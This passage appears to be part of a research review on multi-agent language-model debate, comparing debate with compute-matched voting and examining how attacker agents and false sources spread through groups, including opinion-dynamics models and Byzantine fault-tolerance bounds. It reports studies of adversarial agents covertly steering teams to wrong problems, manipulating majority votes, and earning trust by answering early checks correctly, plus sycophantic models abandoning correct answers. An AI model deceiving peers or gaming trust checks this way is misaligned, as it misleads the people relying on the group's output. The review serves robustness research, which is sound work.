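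Peers' reasons are not a reliable guide to the right answer either. Hao and colleagues invented plausible arguments for wrong answers and tested them on cases where GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o gave the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when a peer merely stated it and 87.0% when the peer also argued for it. The figures were 20.0% and 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 23.4% and 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. The arguments were longer than the bare answers, which may explain some of the increase, but a method that makes agents more responsive to reasons could clearly raise b along with a.

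An external check is more promising. *PACE* extends the flip model to a verifier that approves or blocks each change of answer. If the verifier allows 90% of the corrections and 20% of the harmful changes in the earlier group (a = 0.3, b = 0.1), a falls to 0.27 and b to 0.02, and the threshold rises from 75% to 93%. A group that starts at 85% now improves to 87.4% in one round. A weaker verifier would still raise that group's accuracy if it allowed 90% of corrections and blocked slightly more than half of the harmful changes. For programming tasks, running the code can provide such a check.

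Newer models may also distinguish better between right and wrong answers when challenged. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested models on arithmetic by challenging their answers fairly confidently. Two Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 22 to 35 points. A Claude Haiku model abandoned right answers more often, by 16.5 points, and most of its susceptibility came from replies that showed no working. These results may not carry over to debates, because arithmetic is easy to recheck and the models faced only a single challenge. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* found that all the frontier models it tested still conformed to peers under some conditions.

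To settle the question, researchers would have to measure both kinds of flip in current models and compare them with flips by agents that reconsider alone. They should record how many peers were right each time, and include both questions that models can check by reasoning and facts that they can only remember. A method would pass if the peers' contribution to a exceeded their contribution to b by enough to raise accuracy, starting from the level at which developers would use the system. It should do so on new questions, without access to the answer key. Researchers should also report the final vote's accuracy and how often the group was unanimously wrong, because agents can improve individually while their remaining mistakes become harder for a vote to correct.

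## Comparing a group with a single model given the same computation

A developer can spend extra computation on a question without any discussion, by sampling more answers and taking a vote. If a debate among five agents beats one answer from the same model, the gain may come from the five attempts rather than the discussion. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated these explanations. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the paper's averages over 14 pairings of a model with a test. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote of five samples 74.7%. The votes were the debaters' own first-round answers, so stopping before the discussion would have used less computation and been about 3 points more accurate.

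### What a fair comparison can hold equal

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually pay by the token. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that a comparison can match:

- thinking tokens, which a model writes while reasoning towards its answer
- total tokens, including everything the models read
- money
- time
- the number of independent samples
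- the use of outside tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code

Researchers can also match the number of calls, meaning how often they prompt a model and get a response.

No comparison can equalize all of these. Nine samples can run side by side, while the second round of a debate has to wait for the first, so a debate that uses the same number of tokens will usually take longer. But exact equality isn't always necessary. A comparison can show that discussion helps if the group beats a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resource, or that it doesn't help if a baseline that used no more does as well as the group. The five votes in *Debate or Vote* are a baseline of the second kind, because the debate included them and then used more computation.

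For total tokens, *PACE* gives the number of single samples that cost as much as a debate. Let K be the number of agents, T the number of rounds, and r the answer's share of the tokens in one sample (the rest being the prompt). The agents make KT calls, each costing at least as much as a sample. In every round after the first, each of the K agents also reads K − 1 messages from its peers, and each message costs a fraction r of a sample. The debate therefore costs as much as

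KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

samples. With three agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, this is 9 + 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 15. The fair opponent for that debate is a vote of 15 samples, although the debate has only three voters and makes only nine calls.

If the prompt contains a long document and r is 0.1, the same debate uses as much computation as 10.2 samples. If the agents reread the messages of all earlier rounds, including their own, the computation at r = 0.5 rises from 15 samples to 22.5. Computation grows quickly with group size because each agent reads every other agent's messages, so ten agents debating for three rounds use as much as 120 samples.

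In an early experiment by Du and colleagues, three agents debating for two rounds beat a vote of three on arithmetic by nearly 13 points. According to the formula, at r = 0.5 that debate used as much computation as nine samples. The result doesn't show how much smaller the difference would have been against a vote of nine.

### What happens when the baseline gets more samples

To see how much the choice of baseline matters, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reread nine published studies covering 516 multi-agent set-ups. The groups' accuracy was on average 4.2 percentage points lower than that of baselines with several samples or a matched budget. In 123 cases, a group beat a single greedy answer, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token, and the study also reported a baseline with several samples. The group's lead disappeared against that second baseline in 53 of these cases. Only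 15 of those 53 leads had been large enough to distinguish from chance.

*PACE* is a new preprint by a single author, and its nine studies are not a representative sample. Six of them began as sceptical audits of multi-agent systems. One supplies 180 of the 516 set-ups, and without it the groups' average disadvantage shrinks to 2.9 points. Groups were 1.2 points behind in the two studies that explicitly matched a resource, compared with 5.1 points where the baseline had several samples without explicit matching. Under the preprint's own statistical model, a new study could find that groups do better. The audit is good evidence that a single greedy answer is too weak a baseline, but weaker evidence that discussion lowers accuracy.

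*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, September 2026) made this comparison directly in a larger experiment. It tested 23 open-weight models, most of them small, because strong models make too few mistakes for debate to correct. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds. The baseline was a majority vote of nine samples, so both methods produced nine answers. The table gives the average accuracy on 100 questions of each kind.

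| Questions | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Exam questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Everyday reasoning | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on everything except arithmetic. It did worse than a vote among nine answers on everyday reasoning, and the other differences between debate and voting were too small to distinguish from zero. Debate did no better than voting even though it used 3.4 times as many total tokens and took 1.6 times as long.

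The debates corrected some mistakes. When the majority was wrong after the first round, groups of copies overturned it 42.9% of the time, and groups of different models did so 63.7% of the time. Wu and colleagues found that groups overturned wrong majorities far less often in logic puzzles. Changes from wrong to right also outnumbered changes from right to wrong. But a vote among nine answers can fix many of the same mistakes, because the six extra answers can outvote a wrong majority among the first three. In ten mixed groups that Ferreira and colleagues followed for up to five rounds, accuracy rose from 84.6% before discussion to 87.2% after one exchange, then levelled off.

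Mixing models did not give discussion an advantage over voting either. Eighty groups of three different models averaged 88.4% after debating, while votes over nine samples from the same three models averaged 89.4%. A mixed group may well be more accurate than copies of one model, but a developer can get that benefit by letting the models vote.

Measurement errors can also make debate look worse than it is. Ferreira and colleagues found that some transcripts had exceeded the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, without triggering a warning. Debate had trailed voting by 1.8 points in their comparison, but the two tied once this error was corrected.

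### A second attempt without peers

Debate lets a model reconsider its answer, which ordinary repeated sampling does not, so *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate with a baseline that also allowed revision. Ten copies of a model answered difficult mathematics and science questions, then revised their answers twice. In the debate, each copy read the other nine's reasoning before revising. In the baseline, each copy received the same instructions to revise but saw only its own previous answer. Across three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as the baseline, with equal or lower accuracy.

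In the worst case, the group's vote was wrong on 32.3% of all questions even though at least one agent had the right answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna take this as a sign that groups discard correct reasoning. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, since one of ten agents can easily pick the right option in a multiple-choice test. Agents also saw only a shortened version of their peers' reasoning, limited to 140 tokens, which handicapped the debate. Two of the models answered only 100 questions from each set, which leaves a margin of error of up to 9.8 points, so a modest benefit or harm from discussion could have been missed for those models.

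Showing debaters messages about the wrong question also gives them the same opportunity without useful peers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tried this on the exam questions from the earlier debates among five Llama agents. Accuracy was 56.7% with real messages and 55.0% with messages from other questions, so the content of the discussion contributed little. A vote of 16 samples scored 58.1% and used 13,982 tokens per question, compared with 19,571 for the debate. The difference in accuracy between the debate and the vote was well within the margin of error. Voting on the debaters' first-round answers would have used 78% fewer tokens than the debate and lowered accuracy by an estimated 0.8 points.

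### Equal thinking and equal space

Comparing by total tokens penalizes debate for the text its agents read, although many providers charge less for reading than for writing. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) matched only thinking tokens. One model had the whole allowance, while five kinds of group each divided it among their agents. The questions required several facts in sequence, such as finding a person, then that person's birthplace, then something about the place. The study is one of the two in the *PACE* audit that explicitly matched a resource.

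Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect the single model to do well. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single model can read, and M the messages that agents write on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The messages can leave out something useful in C, but they can't contain information about the answer that was not already there. An ideal reader of C would therefore be right at least as often as an ideal reader of M. Real models are not ideal readers, and a peer's message may help one notice something it had overlooked. A debater can usually read the question as well as the messages, so the inequality doesn't imply that debate makes an agent worse.

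With 500 thinking tokens, the single model averaged 39.0%, debate 38.0%, and a group that worked through the question in steps 37.6%. With only 100, debate led 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela set that result aside because 100 tokens leave almost no room for reasoning. They report that at larger budgets the single model was always either the best system or statistically tied with the best. They count two systems as tied if their 95% confidence intervals overlap, which is a lenient test.

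In one clear exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 500 tokens scored 60.0% alone on one set of questions and 66.0% in a debate. Tran and Kiela point out that a single call to Gemini tended to show much less thinking than its allowance permitted, while a group showed more because it made several calls. When they prompted the single model to think for longer, its score rose from 39.1% to 42.3% on the other set of questions but fell from 60.0% to 45.0% on the set where debate had led. Unused thinking may therefore not fully explain debate's advantage.

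Methods given the same token limit can use very different amounts of it. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) allowed every method up to 960 tokens per question. On questions requiring several facts, a typical vote of three used 26 to 117 tokens, depending on the model, while a typical debate used 422 to 518. Debate was the best method in one of four combinations of model and test, where it scored 43.7% and the vote scored 40.3%. But debate also wrote several times as much, so the win doesn't show that discussion helped. On school mathematics, the same model scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with the vote.

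Reading peers' messages can leave an agent less room to reason. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, study agents whose reading and writing must fit in the same context window. Suppose the window holds 2,000 tokens, the question and instructions take up 250, and each peer's message takes up 300. An agent in a group of three has 1,150 tokens left for reasoning, and an agent in a group of six has only 250. Across five open-weight models and four kinds of task, independent voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of 980 matched settings. The difference nearly disappeared when the window was large. When space is ample, the main drawback of debate is therefore likely to be wasted money rather than lower accuracy.

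### When agents use tools

All these experiments used questions that a model can answer from its prompt or its memory. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested agents that search the web, edit software and carry out office tasks. (This is a different team from the Kim, Garg and colleagues who studied correlated errors.) They compared a single agent with four kinds of group in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The single agent could take as many steps as a whole group. The paper was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

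The effect of adding agents depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, groups with a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. One agent could read the news while another read company filings, and the coordinator combined their findings. In a planning task based on Minecraft, success fell from 56.8% for a single agent to between 17.0% and 34.6% for groups. Crafting an object took the single agent three steps, each depending on the one before. Groups divided this work into jobs such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see.

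The best predictor of whether adding agents would help was a single agent's success rate. Once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, additional agents were unlikely to help. Kim, Gu and colleagues report that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of configurations on two further tests involving software repairs and command-line work. They call it a practical rule for choosing a design and don't claim it holds universally.

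Giving groups and single agents equal steps did not give them equal tokens here either. The preprint estimates that groups needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent to reach the same performance. Groups did worse at planning despite using more tokens, which is strong evidence against them on that task. Their gains in finance are harder to interpret because the extra tokens may have contributed, though the 28-point improvement suggests that dividing the work also helped.

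The preprint also reports that groups of isolated agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and groups with a coordinator 4.4-fold. The abstract of the published article mentions error amplification but gives neither number. Both numbers are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not ratios of wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the preprint's amplification is only about 1.1- to 1.3-fold. The 17.2-fold figure also doesn't apply to independent voting, because the system joined the isolated agents' outputs together without a vote.

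### Matching exposure as well as computation

These comparisons included no planted falsehoods, so they measure accuracy and give only indirect evidence about resistance to misinformation. The most accurate method on clean questions could still suffer most when a source is false. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Tran and Kiela predict that groups will catch up with a single model, and sometimes overtake it, when distracting or corrupted text makes the relevant information harder for one model to use. A false passage could also make that information harder to use.

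A baseline for robustness therefore has to match exposure as well as computation. Suppose that one of three debating agents is given a false passage and the debate uses as much computation as 15 samples from a single model. The baseline should be 15 samples generated without communication, with the passage given to five of them. If only one of the 15 were given the passage, the vote would benefit from a smaller share of exposed samples as well as from more computation.

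The earlier two-answer example shows how much this can matter. In that example, a model is right 80% of the time without the false passage and 40% of the time with it. The table compares a vote of three samples with a vote of 15, where the same share of samples is generated with the false passage.

| Share that read the false passage | Vote of three is right | Vote of 15 is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 99.6% |
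| One third | 76.8% | 93.1% |
| Two thirds | 54.4% | 61.0% |
| All | 35.2% | 21.3% |

If a debate with one exposed agent scored 85%, it would beat the vote of three samples but lose to the vote of 15. If every agent had read the passage, the extra samples would make the baseline worse, and a debate could beat it while doing no better than one exposed model. Copies of one model share many errors, so the accuracy of real votes would change much less between three samples and 15. Researchers therefore have to measure the baseline with the model in question.

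Comparisons should also include a version of the baseline from *The Cost of Consensus*, in which agents revise alone. The agent that read the false passage would keep it in its prompt and reconsider its answer as often as a debater does. Without this baseline, debate could appear to correct a false claim that the agent would have dropped by itself on a second reading. If the group can run code or search the web, the single model needs the same tools.

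The main results in favour of groups do not come from comparisons with a single model given the same fault and the same computation. Ju and colleagues did not test a lone coder given the same false fact, and Huang, Zhou and colleagues used a single agent that had no fault. The repairs that McAllister and colleagues observed are a sound guide to building a chain of agents, but a single model might have done just as well with the same number of calls.

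Several results against groups, including those of Wolf and colleagues and the main result of *Believed but Not Said*, are not fair comparisons either, because nobody tried to deceive the baseline. *Believed but Not Said* comes closer when it compares the group with a lone agent facing the same attacker. But the lone agent's conversation used far fewer model calls, and the result was too uncertain to rule out either a small benefit or a small harm from honest peers.

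Claims that discussion fails to help are easier to establish, because the baseline can use less computation than the group. The exposure-matched samples of Becker and colleagues are one such baseline. A debate that does no better than those samples has failed to help despite using more computation. If the debate does better, the researchers still have to try a larger vote.

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* compares votes taken before and after discussion, with the same adversary taking part in both. Groups of GPT-3.5 agents lost 20 to 30 points after discussion, which shows that discussion made them less accurate than a method that used less computation and had the same exposure to the adversary. The GPT-4o groups gained 8.8 points on legal questions, but their final vote had used more computation than the first, so the gain doesn't yet show that discussion is better than other uses of the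 same computation.

Researchers could test this by taking 15 votes and setting five of them to the adversary's answer. With two possible answers and honest votes that are independently right 80% of the time, going from three votes to 15 would raise accuracy only from 64.0% to 67.8%, because at least eight of the ten honest votes would have to be right. Extra votes would help more if the honest mistakes were spread over several wrong answers. An 8.8-point gain might remain in that comparison, and it would then be evidence that a strong model's discussion can resist an adversary better than voting does.

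## Whether adding honest agents dilutes a false source

If redundancy works, one false source should matter less in a larger group. Dilution is the part of this protection that comes only from outnumbering misled agents in the vote. For example, one wrong vote has less effect among nine votes than among three. A larger group might also protect its members during the conversation, because each reads more messages from honest peers. But an honest agent that accepts the false answer no longer helps to outvote it, so dilution depends on how many agents the false source can persuade.

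### One partner or nine

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang and colleagues tested whether honest peers protect each other. They compared nine honest agents in a group with one attacker to a single honest agent paired with one attacker. The single agent had the persona of one of the nine, and both versions used the same questions, models, opening message and private question after each round. Each of six models discussed 30 questions in both versions.

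Of the lone agents, 45.6% ended up with the false answer, compared with 39.3% of the honest agents in the groups. Among agents that had known the right answer beforehand, the figures were 38.6% and 33.0%. Both rates were about a seventh lower with the additional peers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This is surprising because the attacker wrote half of all the messages in a pair but only a tenth in a group. If the harm depended on the attacker's share of the conversation, it should have fallen much further. But each agent could see the previous five rounds, which contained five messages from the attacker in both versions, out of ten in a pair and 50 in a group. We would expect this result if repetition of the claim caused most of the harm and the surrounding messages did little to counter it.

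Another possibility is that honest peers did help, but those that began endorsing the false answer cancelled out the benefit. In the conversations with three attackers, honest agents publicly endorsed the false answer in 19.7% of their turns. At that rate, seven honest agents would add about 1.4 endorsements per round to the attackers' three.

The average also hides large differences between models. The table shows the share of honest agents that ended up with the false answer.

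| Model | Alone with the attacker | In a group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| HY3-preview | 20.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 23.3% | 14.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 56.7% | 43.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 43.3% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 46.7% | 70.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.3% | 45.9% |

GPT-OSS-120B did an estimated 37.4 points better in a group than alone (interval 15.2 to 57.0), while Gemini did 24.1 points worse. Each lone-agent figure is based on only 30 agents, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The small average effect is therefore weak evidence that group size makes no difference, and better evidence that developers can't count on a larger group to help.

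### The number of false sources and their share

Adding honest agents to a group with one attacker makes the group larger and reduces the attacker's share of it. Researchers can separate the effects of these two changes by adding attackers in proportion, which keeps the share constant as the group grows. According to Huang and colleagues, *How Does Adversarial Influence Scale in Multi-Agent Systems?* (2026) relates the damage to both the number and the share of deceivers.

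A vote without discussion shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a question has two possible answers, honest agents are independently right 70% of the time, and attackers always vote for the wrong answer.

| Agents | Majority is right with one attacker | Majority is right when a third are attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| 9 | 80.6% | 42.0% |
| 15 | 90.7% | 38.3% |

With one attacker, a larger group is much safer. But when a third of the agents are attackers and honest agents are right 70% of the time, only 47% of all votes are right on average, so a larger group makes a wrong majority more likely. If honest agents are right more than 75% of the time, more than half of all votes are right and a larger group helps. At 90%, the majority's accuracy would rise from 81.0% with three agents to 93.0% with 15.

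Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, found the same pattern in groups that talked before voting. They added text to the input designed to mislead one model, the only one the attacker knew. In most tests, the agents had to decide whether a request was harmful or safe, and the attack succeeded if the majority called a harmful request safe. The attack tended to succeed less often as the group grew from two to six agents, and less often still in tests where one targeted agent faced up to 100 copies of Llama 3. But when the targeted agents always made up a third of the group, the attack's influence rose as the group grew from three agents to 15.

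Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to majority voting and the use of only one manipulated agent. Judging from the table, voting could also explain the rise, so their results don't show that a false message becomes more persuasive in a larger group. Their two-agent groups are also hard to compare with the larger ones, because both agents had to agree for the attack to succeed, while larger groups needed only a majority.

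The choice of honest agent could matter more than the number of honest agents. When the attack targeted Qwen2, it succeeded 96.5% of the time if Qwen2's partner was Llama 3 and 7.6% if the partner was Vicuna. A developer who adds different models to a group therefore changes both its size and its mix of models.

Larger teams did worse in *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). One agent in a team of programmers covertly steered the discussion towards a different problem from the one the user had set. After two rounds of discussion, teams of three solved 56% of the problems and teams of six solved 31%, even though the attacker's share of the team had halved. In teams of three, accuracy also fell as the number of rounds rose from one to four.

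Xie and colleagues conclude that larger teams and longer discussions amplify the attack. However, they do not report how teams of each size performed without an attacker, so the larger teams may have been worse at writing a program together. Another result complicates this explanation, because removing the malicious agent under a different attack lowered accuracy on the same kind of problem. Xie and colleagues suggest that the team did worse because it had one fewer member. The first attack also changed the task rather than an answer, and outvoting an attacker is of little use once the whole team is working on the wrong problem.

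*Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) compares each group with an honest group of the same size. One compromised agent raised the rate of harmful outputs by 14 to 32 points in systems of two to eight agents, with no clear trend as the systems grew. These results measure harmful behaviour rather than false beliefs. The compromised agent was also the "solver" or "synthesizer" at every size, so it stayed in an influential position as agents were added. Kraidia and colleagues likewise report that adding agents or rounds to a debate did not reliably reduce an adversary's persuasive effect.

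Group size can change how agents behave even when nobody plants a falsehood. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction could strengthen models' individual biases, create new ones or reverse their preferences, and that these effects did not change linearly with group size. Experiments on three or ten agents are therefore a poor basis for predicting how a hundred would behave.

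### An agent that never changes its mind

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, explain the effect of group size with a model of opinion change from the social sciences, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. An agent's opinion is a set of probabilities, one for each possible answer. In each round, the agent combines its original opinion, its current opinion and its peers' current opinions:

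bᵢ(t + 1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) × [αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) × Σ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)]

Here bᵢ(t) is agent i's opinion in round t, and sᵢ is its original opinion. The agent's stubbornness γᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it always gives to its original opinion. It gives a share αᵢ of the remaining weight to its current opinion and the rest to its peers. The share of this peer weight that goes to agent j is wᵢⱼ, and these shares add up to 1.

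Suppose that three agents discuss a question. One is certain of a false answer and never updates, and the other two initially give that answer a probability of zero. The honest agents have no attachment to their original opinions (γ = 0), give half the weight to their current opinions (α = 0.5), and divide their attention equally between their two peers. If both honest agents currently give the false answer a probability x, then after the next round they give it

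0.5x + 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5x) = 0.25 + 0.75x

The probability is 25% after one round, 44% after two and 58% after three, and it approaches 100%. The honest agents can only move towards the stubborn one, because nothing moves them the other way. In a group of ten, the stubborn agent receives a ninth of each honest agent's attention instead of half, so the probability rises more slowly but still approaches 100%.

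If the honest agents are somewhat attached to their original opinions (γ = 0.2), they settle at a compromise. The table shows the probability they give to the false answer. In the last column, the stubborn agent keeps half of everyone's attention however large the group is.

| Agents | No attachment, after ten rounds | No attachment, eventually | Some attachment, eventually | Some attachment, attention fixed at half |
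|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 44% | 100% | 18% | 50% |
| 100 | 5% | 100% | 2% | 50% |

In this model, adding honest agents therefore delays the takeover if the agents have no attachment to their original opinions. It protects them if they have some attachment and the newcomers draw their attention away from the stubborn agent. If the stubborn agent keeps the same share of their attention, adding honest agents has no effect on their opinions, though we can't tell from Huang and colleagues' test whether this happened to their agents.

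The result also depends on which agents communicate with each other. In a star network, each outer agent exchanges messages only with the central agent. If the stubborn agent is at the centre, the honest agents receive only its messages. With the same values of γ and α, they settle at 67% in favour of the false answer, however many there are.

Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions with six language models, on everyday reasoning questions and on choosing a suitable software tool. They measured how often honest agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one over ten rounds. They used only questions that every honest agent answered correctly at the end of a discussion without an attacker. In groups of six, honest agents made this switch 65% of the time with the attacker at the centre of a star, 33% when every agent heard every other, and 24% with the attacker at the edge of a star.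 Increasing the group from four agents to eight generally reduced the harm but did not fully remove the advantage of a central position.

Huang and colleagues cite *NetSafe* (2025) for the finding that misinformation spreads further in densely connected networks. That finding is consistent with the difference between the last two arrangements, but the most harmful arrangement was a star, which has few connections. In a star, only the central agent can reach all the others directly, so whether a star is safer than a dense network depends on which agent has the false information.

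After the researchers fitted its parameters, the opinion model accounted for 85 to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the agents reported. When they fitted it on only the first seven rounds, it still accounted for 77 to 97% of the variation in the last three. However, opinions usually settled within ten rounds, so a forecast of no further change might also have predicted those rounds well.

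The model also leaves out much of what earlier experiments found. It has no term for whether an answer is true or well argued, so right and wrong answers spread equally easily. In the model, influence rises smoothly with the number of peers holding an opinion, whereas the deciding agents that Ko and colleagues tested lost accuracy most sharply when adversaries became a majority. Each agent in the model also divides a fixed total of attention among its peers, so an extra honest peer weakens the attacker only if it draws attention away from the attacker. Whether language models divide their attention this way still needs to be tested.

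Instead of adding honest agents, a group can give less weight to unreliable ones. Abedini and colleagues gave the agents ten questions with known answers, then showed each agent trust scores for its peers based on their results. For Qwen3-235B, this reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 3%. But an attacker that answered the first questions correctly earned a high trust score, which raised its success rate to 61%. Occasional checks on later questions reduced this to 8%. For GPT-5 mini, the same checks reduced this attacker's success rate from 83% to 35%, which was still higher than the 19% without trust scores.

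An honest agent that has read one false page could cause the same problem without intending to. It would answer most of the earlier questions correctly, so its peers would trust it on the one question where its source is wrong.

### Why larger groups help in some experiments

Liu and colleagues found that attack success fell, while Huang and colleagues found a small effect of peers in *Believed but Not Said*. These results are compatible because Liu and colleagues measured the majority's decision, while Huang and colleagues measured individual agents. By Condorcet's theorem, extra agents can make the majority more reliable even if they do nothing to protect each other, provided that each is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent.

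If agents vote before reading each other's messages, a false source affects only the votes of agents that have read it. Once they exchange messages, those agents can persuade others, whose votes are then affected too. A developer who wants honest agents to dilute the false source is therefore safer taking the vote before the exchange.

The two experiments also differed in how much contact agents had with the false source. In *Believed but Not Said*, a larger group did not reduce anyone's contact with the attacker. In Liu and colleagues' larger groups, each agent read a random selection of its peers' responses, so with 101 agents, most would rarely have read a message from the targeted agent. Limited contact may therefore explain the fall in attack success as much as the number of votes does.

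The number of rounds matters for the same reason. In the opinion model with a group of ten, honest agents with no attachment to their original opinions give the false answer a probability of 44% after ten rounds and 60% after sixteen. A short test could make a large group look resistant when it is only slow to adopt the false answer. The claim's influence also grows if agents copy it into their own messages, even if the original source adds nothing more.

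Adding honest agents does not dilute bad input that every agent reads. *More Agents Helps but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) tested independent voting with one to 25 samples on mathematics problems containing typing errors and stray punctuation. Accuracy rose as samples were added, mostly between one and five, but at every size it stayed lower on the altered problems than on the clean ones. Typing errors are not false claims, but the same limit applies when a search tool gives every agent the same false page, because the added agents read it too.

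*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) compared two designs in a simulated market. In one, three analyst agents with different sources passed their views to two coordinators. In the other, a single agent read social media, news and company data. Both designs had the same tools, prompts and budgets. When an attacker supplied relentlessly negative signals, the single agent's views shifted further and its trading results suffered more. The designs differed in how information was divided as well as in the number of agents, and the paper attributes the multi-agent design's advantage to message passing between agents with varied sources. A developer hoping to dilute a false source should therefore check what a new agent will read before counting it as an additional honest agent.

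## Whether fault-tolerance bounds hold for agents that can be persuaded

Engineers protect a computer against a broken processor by running the same calculation on several processors and taking a majority vote. A theorem from 1980 gives how many processors are needed to tolerate a given number of faulty ones, and researchers have begun to apply it to language models. If the theorem also held for language-model agents, a developer could calculate how many honest agents a group needs instead of finding out by experiment. A group of ten, for example, could tolerate three bad agents.

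### Three participants and one liar

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) considers processors that each hold a value, such as a clock reading, and exchange messages so that they all end up with the same list of values. This is difficult because a faulty processor may send different values to different peers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retells the problem as a story about generals camped with their army outside an enemy city, who communicate by messenger and include some traitors. Engineers now call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including sending false messages.

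In the story, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

Suppose a commander has two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. The commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 says he was told to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying, or the commander gave them different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must do the same thing in both. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 has to attack. He must therefore attack whenever the commander tells him to. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to, so a treacherous commander can make one attack while the other retreats. Exchanging more messages doesn't help. Before Pease and colleagues published their proof,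 engineers generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal one has two true versions and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants report truthfully, so they have the same three versions and make the same decision.

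In general, n participants can tolerate f Byzantine ones only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

We have just seen that three generals can't tolerate one traitor, and it follows that nine participants can't tolerate three liars. If nine could, three generals could tolerate a traitor by each playing the parts of three participants, since the traitor would control only three of the nine.

Ten participants can tolerate three liars because any two sets of seven share at least four members, at least one of whom is honest. In the procedure of Pease and colleagues, each participant looks for a set of at least seven whose reports about a given value all match. If an honest participant holds the value, the seven honest ones always form such a set. Two such sets can't support different values because they share an honest member. If a participant finds no such set, it runs a smaller version of the procedure that leaves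 out the participant whose value is in doubt. In a group of nine with three liars, only six are honest, and two sets of six may share just three members, who could all be liars.

This protection requires a lot of communication. Lamport and colleagues' method takes four rounds and 3,609 messages to share one participant's value in a group of ten while tolerating three liars.

The bound is less strict if participants sign their messages with unforgeable signatures. A commander who gives two different orders then exposes himself, because the lieutenants can compare the signed orders. With signatures, 2f + 1 participants are enough to tolerate f faults, so ten can tolerate four. A shared chat has a similar effect, since every agent reads the same messages.

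### Agreement without truth

Once all the honest participants have the same list of values, they can reach the same result by applying the same rule to it, such as taking the majority value. If they all started with the same value, they keep it, because they make up more than two thirds of the group.

Agreement does not make the agreed value true. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their solution only ensures that all the processors use the same ones. They recommend using several separate devices, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system. For language models, the equivalent would be consulting separate sources. If seven honest agents have all read the same false page, they start with the same false answer, and the theorem guarantees that they keep it.

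The guarantee is also weaker when honest participants disagree. Lamport and colleagues note that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan could be called bad. This is reasonable for battle plans, but an answer to a factual question can be wrong even when honest agents are almost evenly divided. Suppose that four of seven honest agents have the right answer to a yes-or-no question and three have the wrong one. Three liars, which is within the bound for a group of ten, can then produce a 6–4 majority for the wrong answer. Honest agents would often disagree. If each of the seven is independently right 80% of the time, they all start with the right answer on only 21% of questions.

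### How persuasion changes the count

Ordinary software can meet the theorem's assumptions about messages, for instance that they arrive and that the receiver knows who sent them. The assumptions about the participants are harder for language models to meet.

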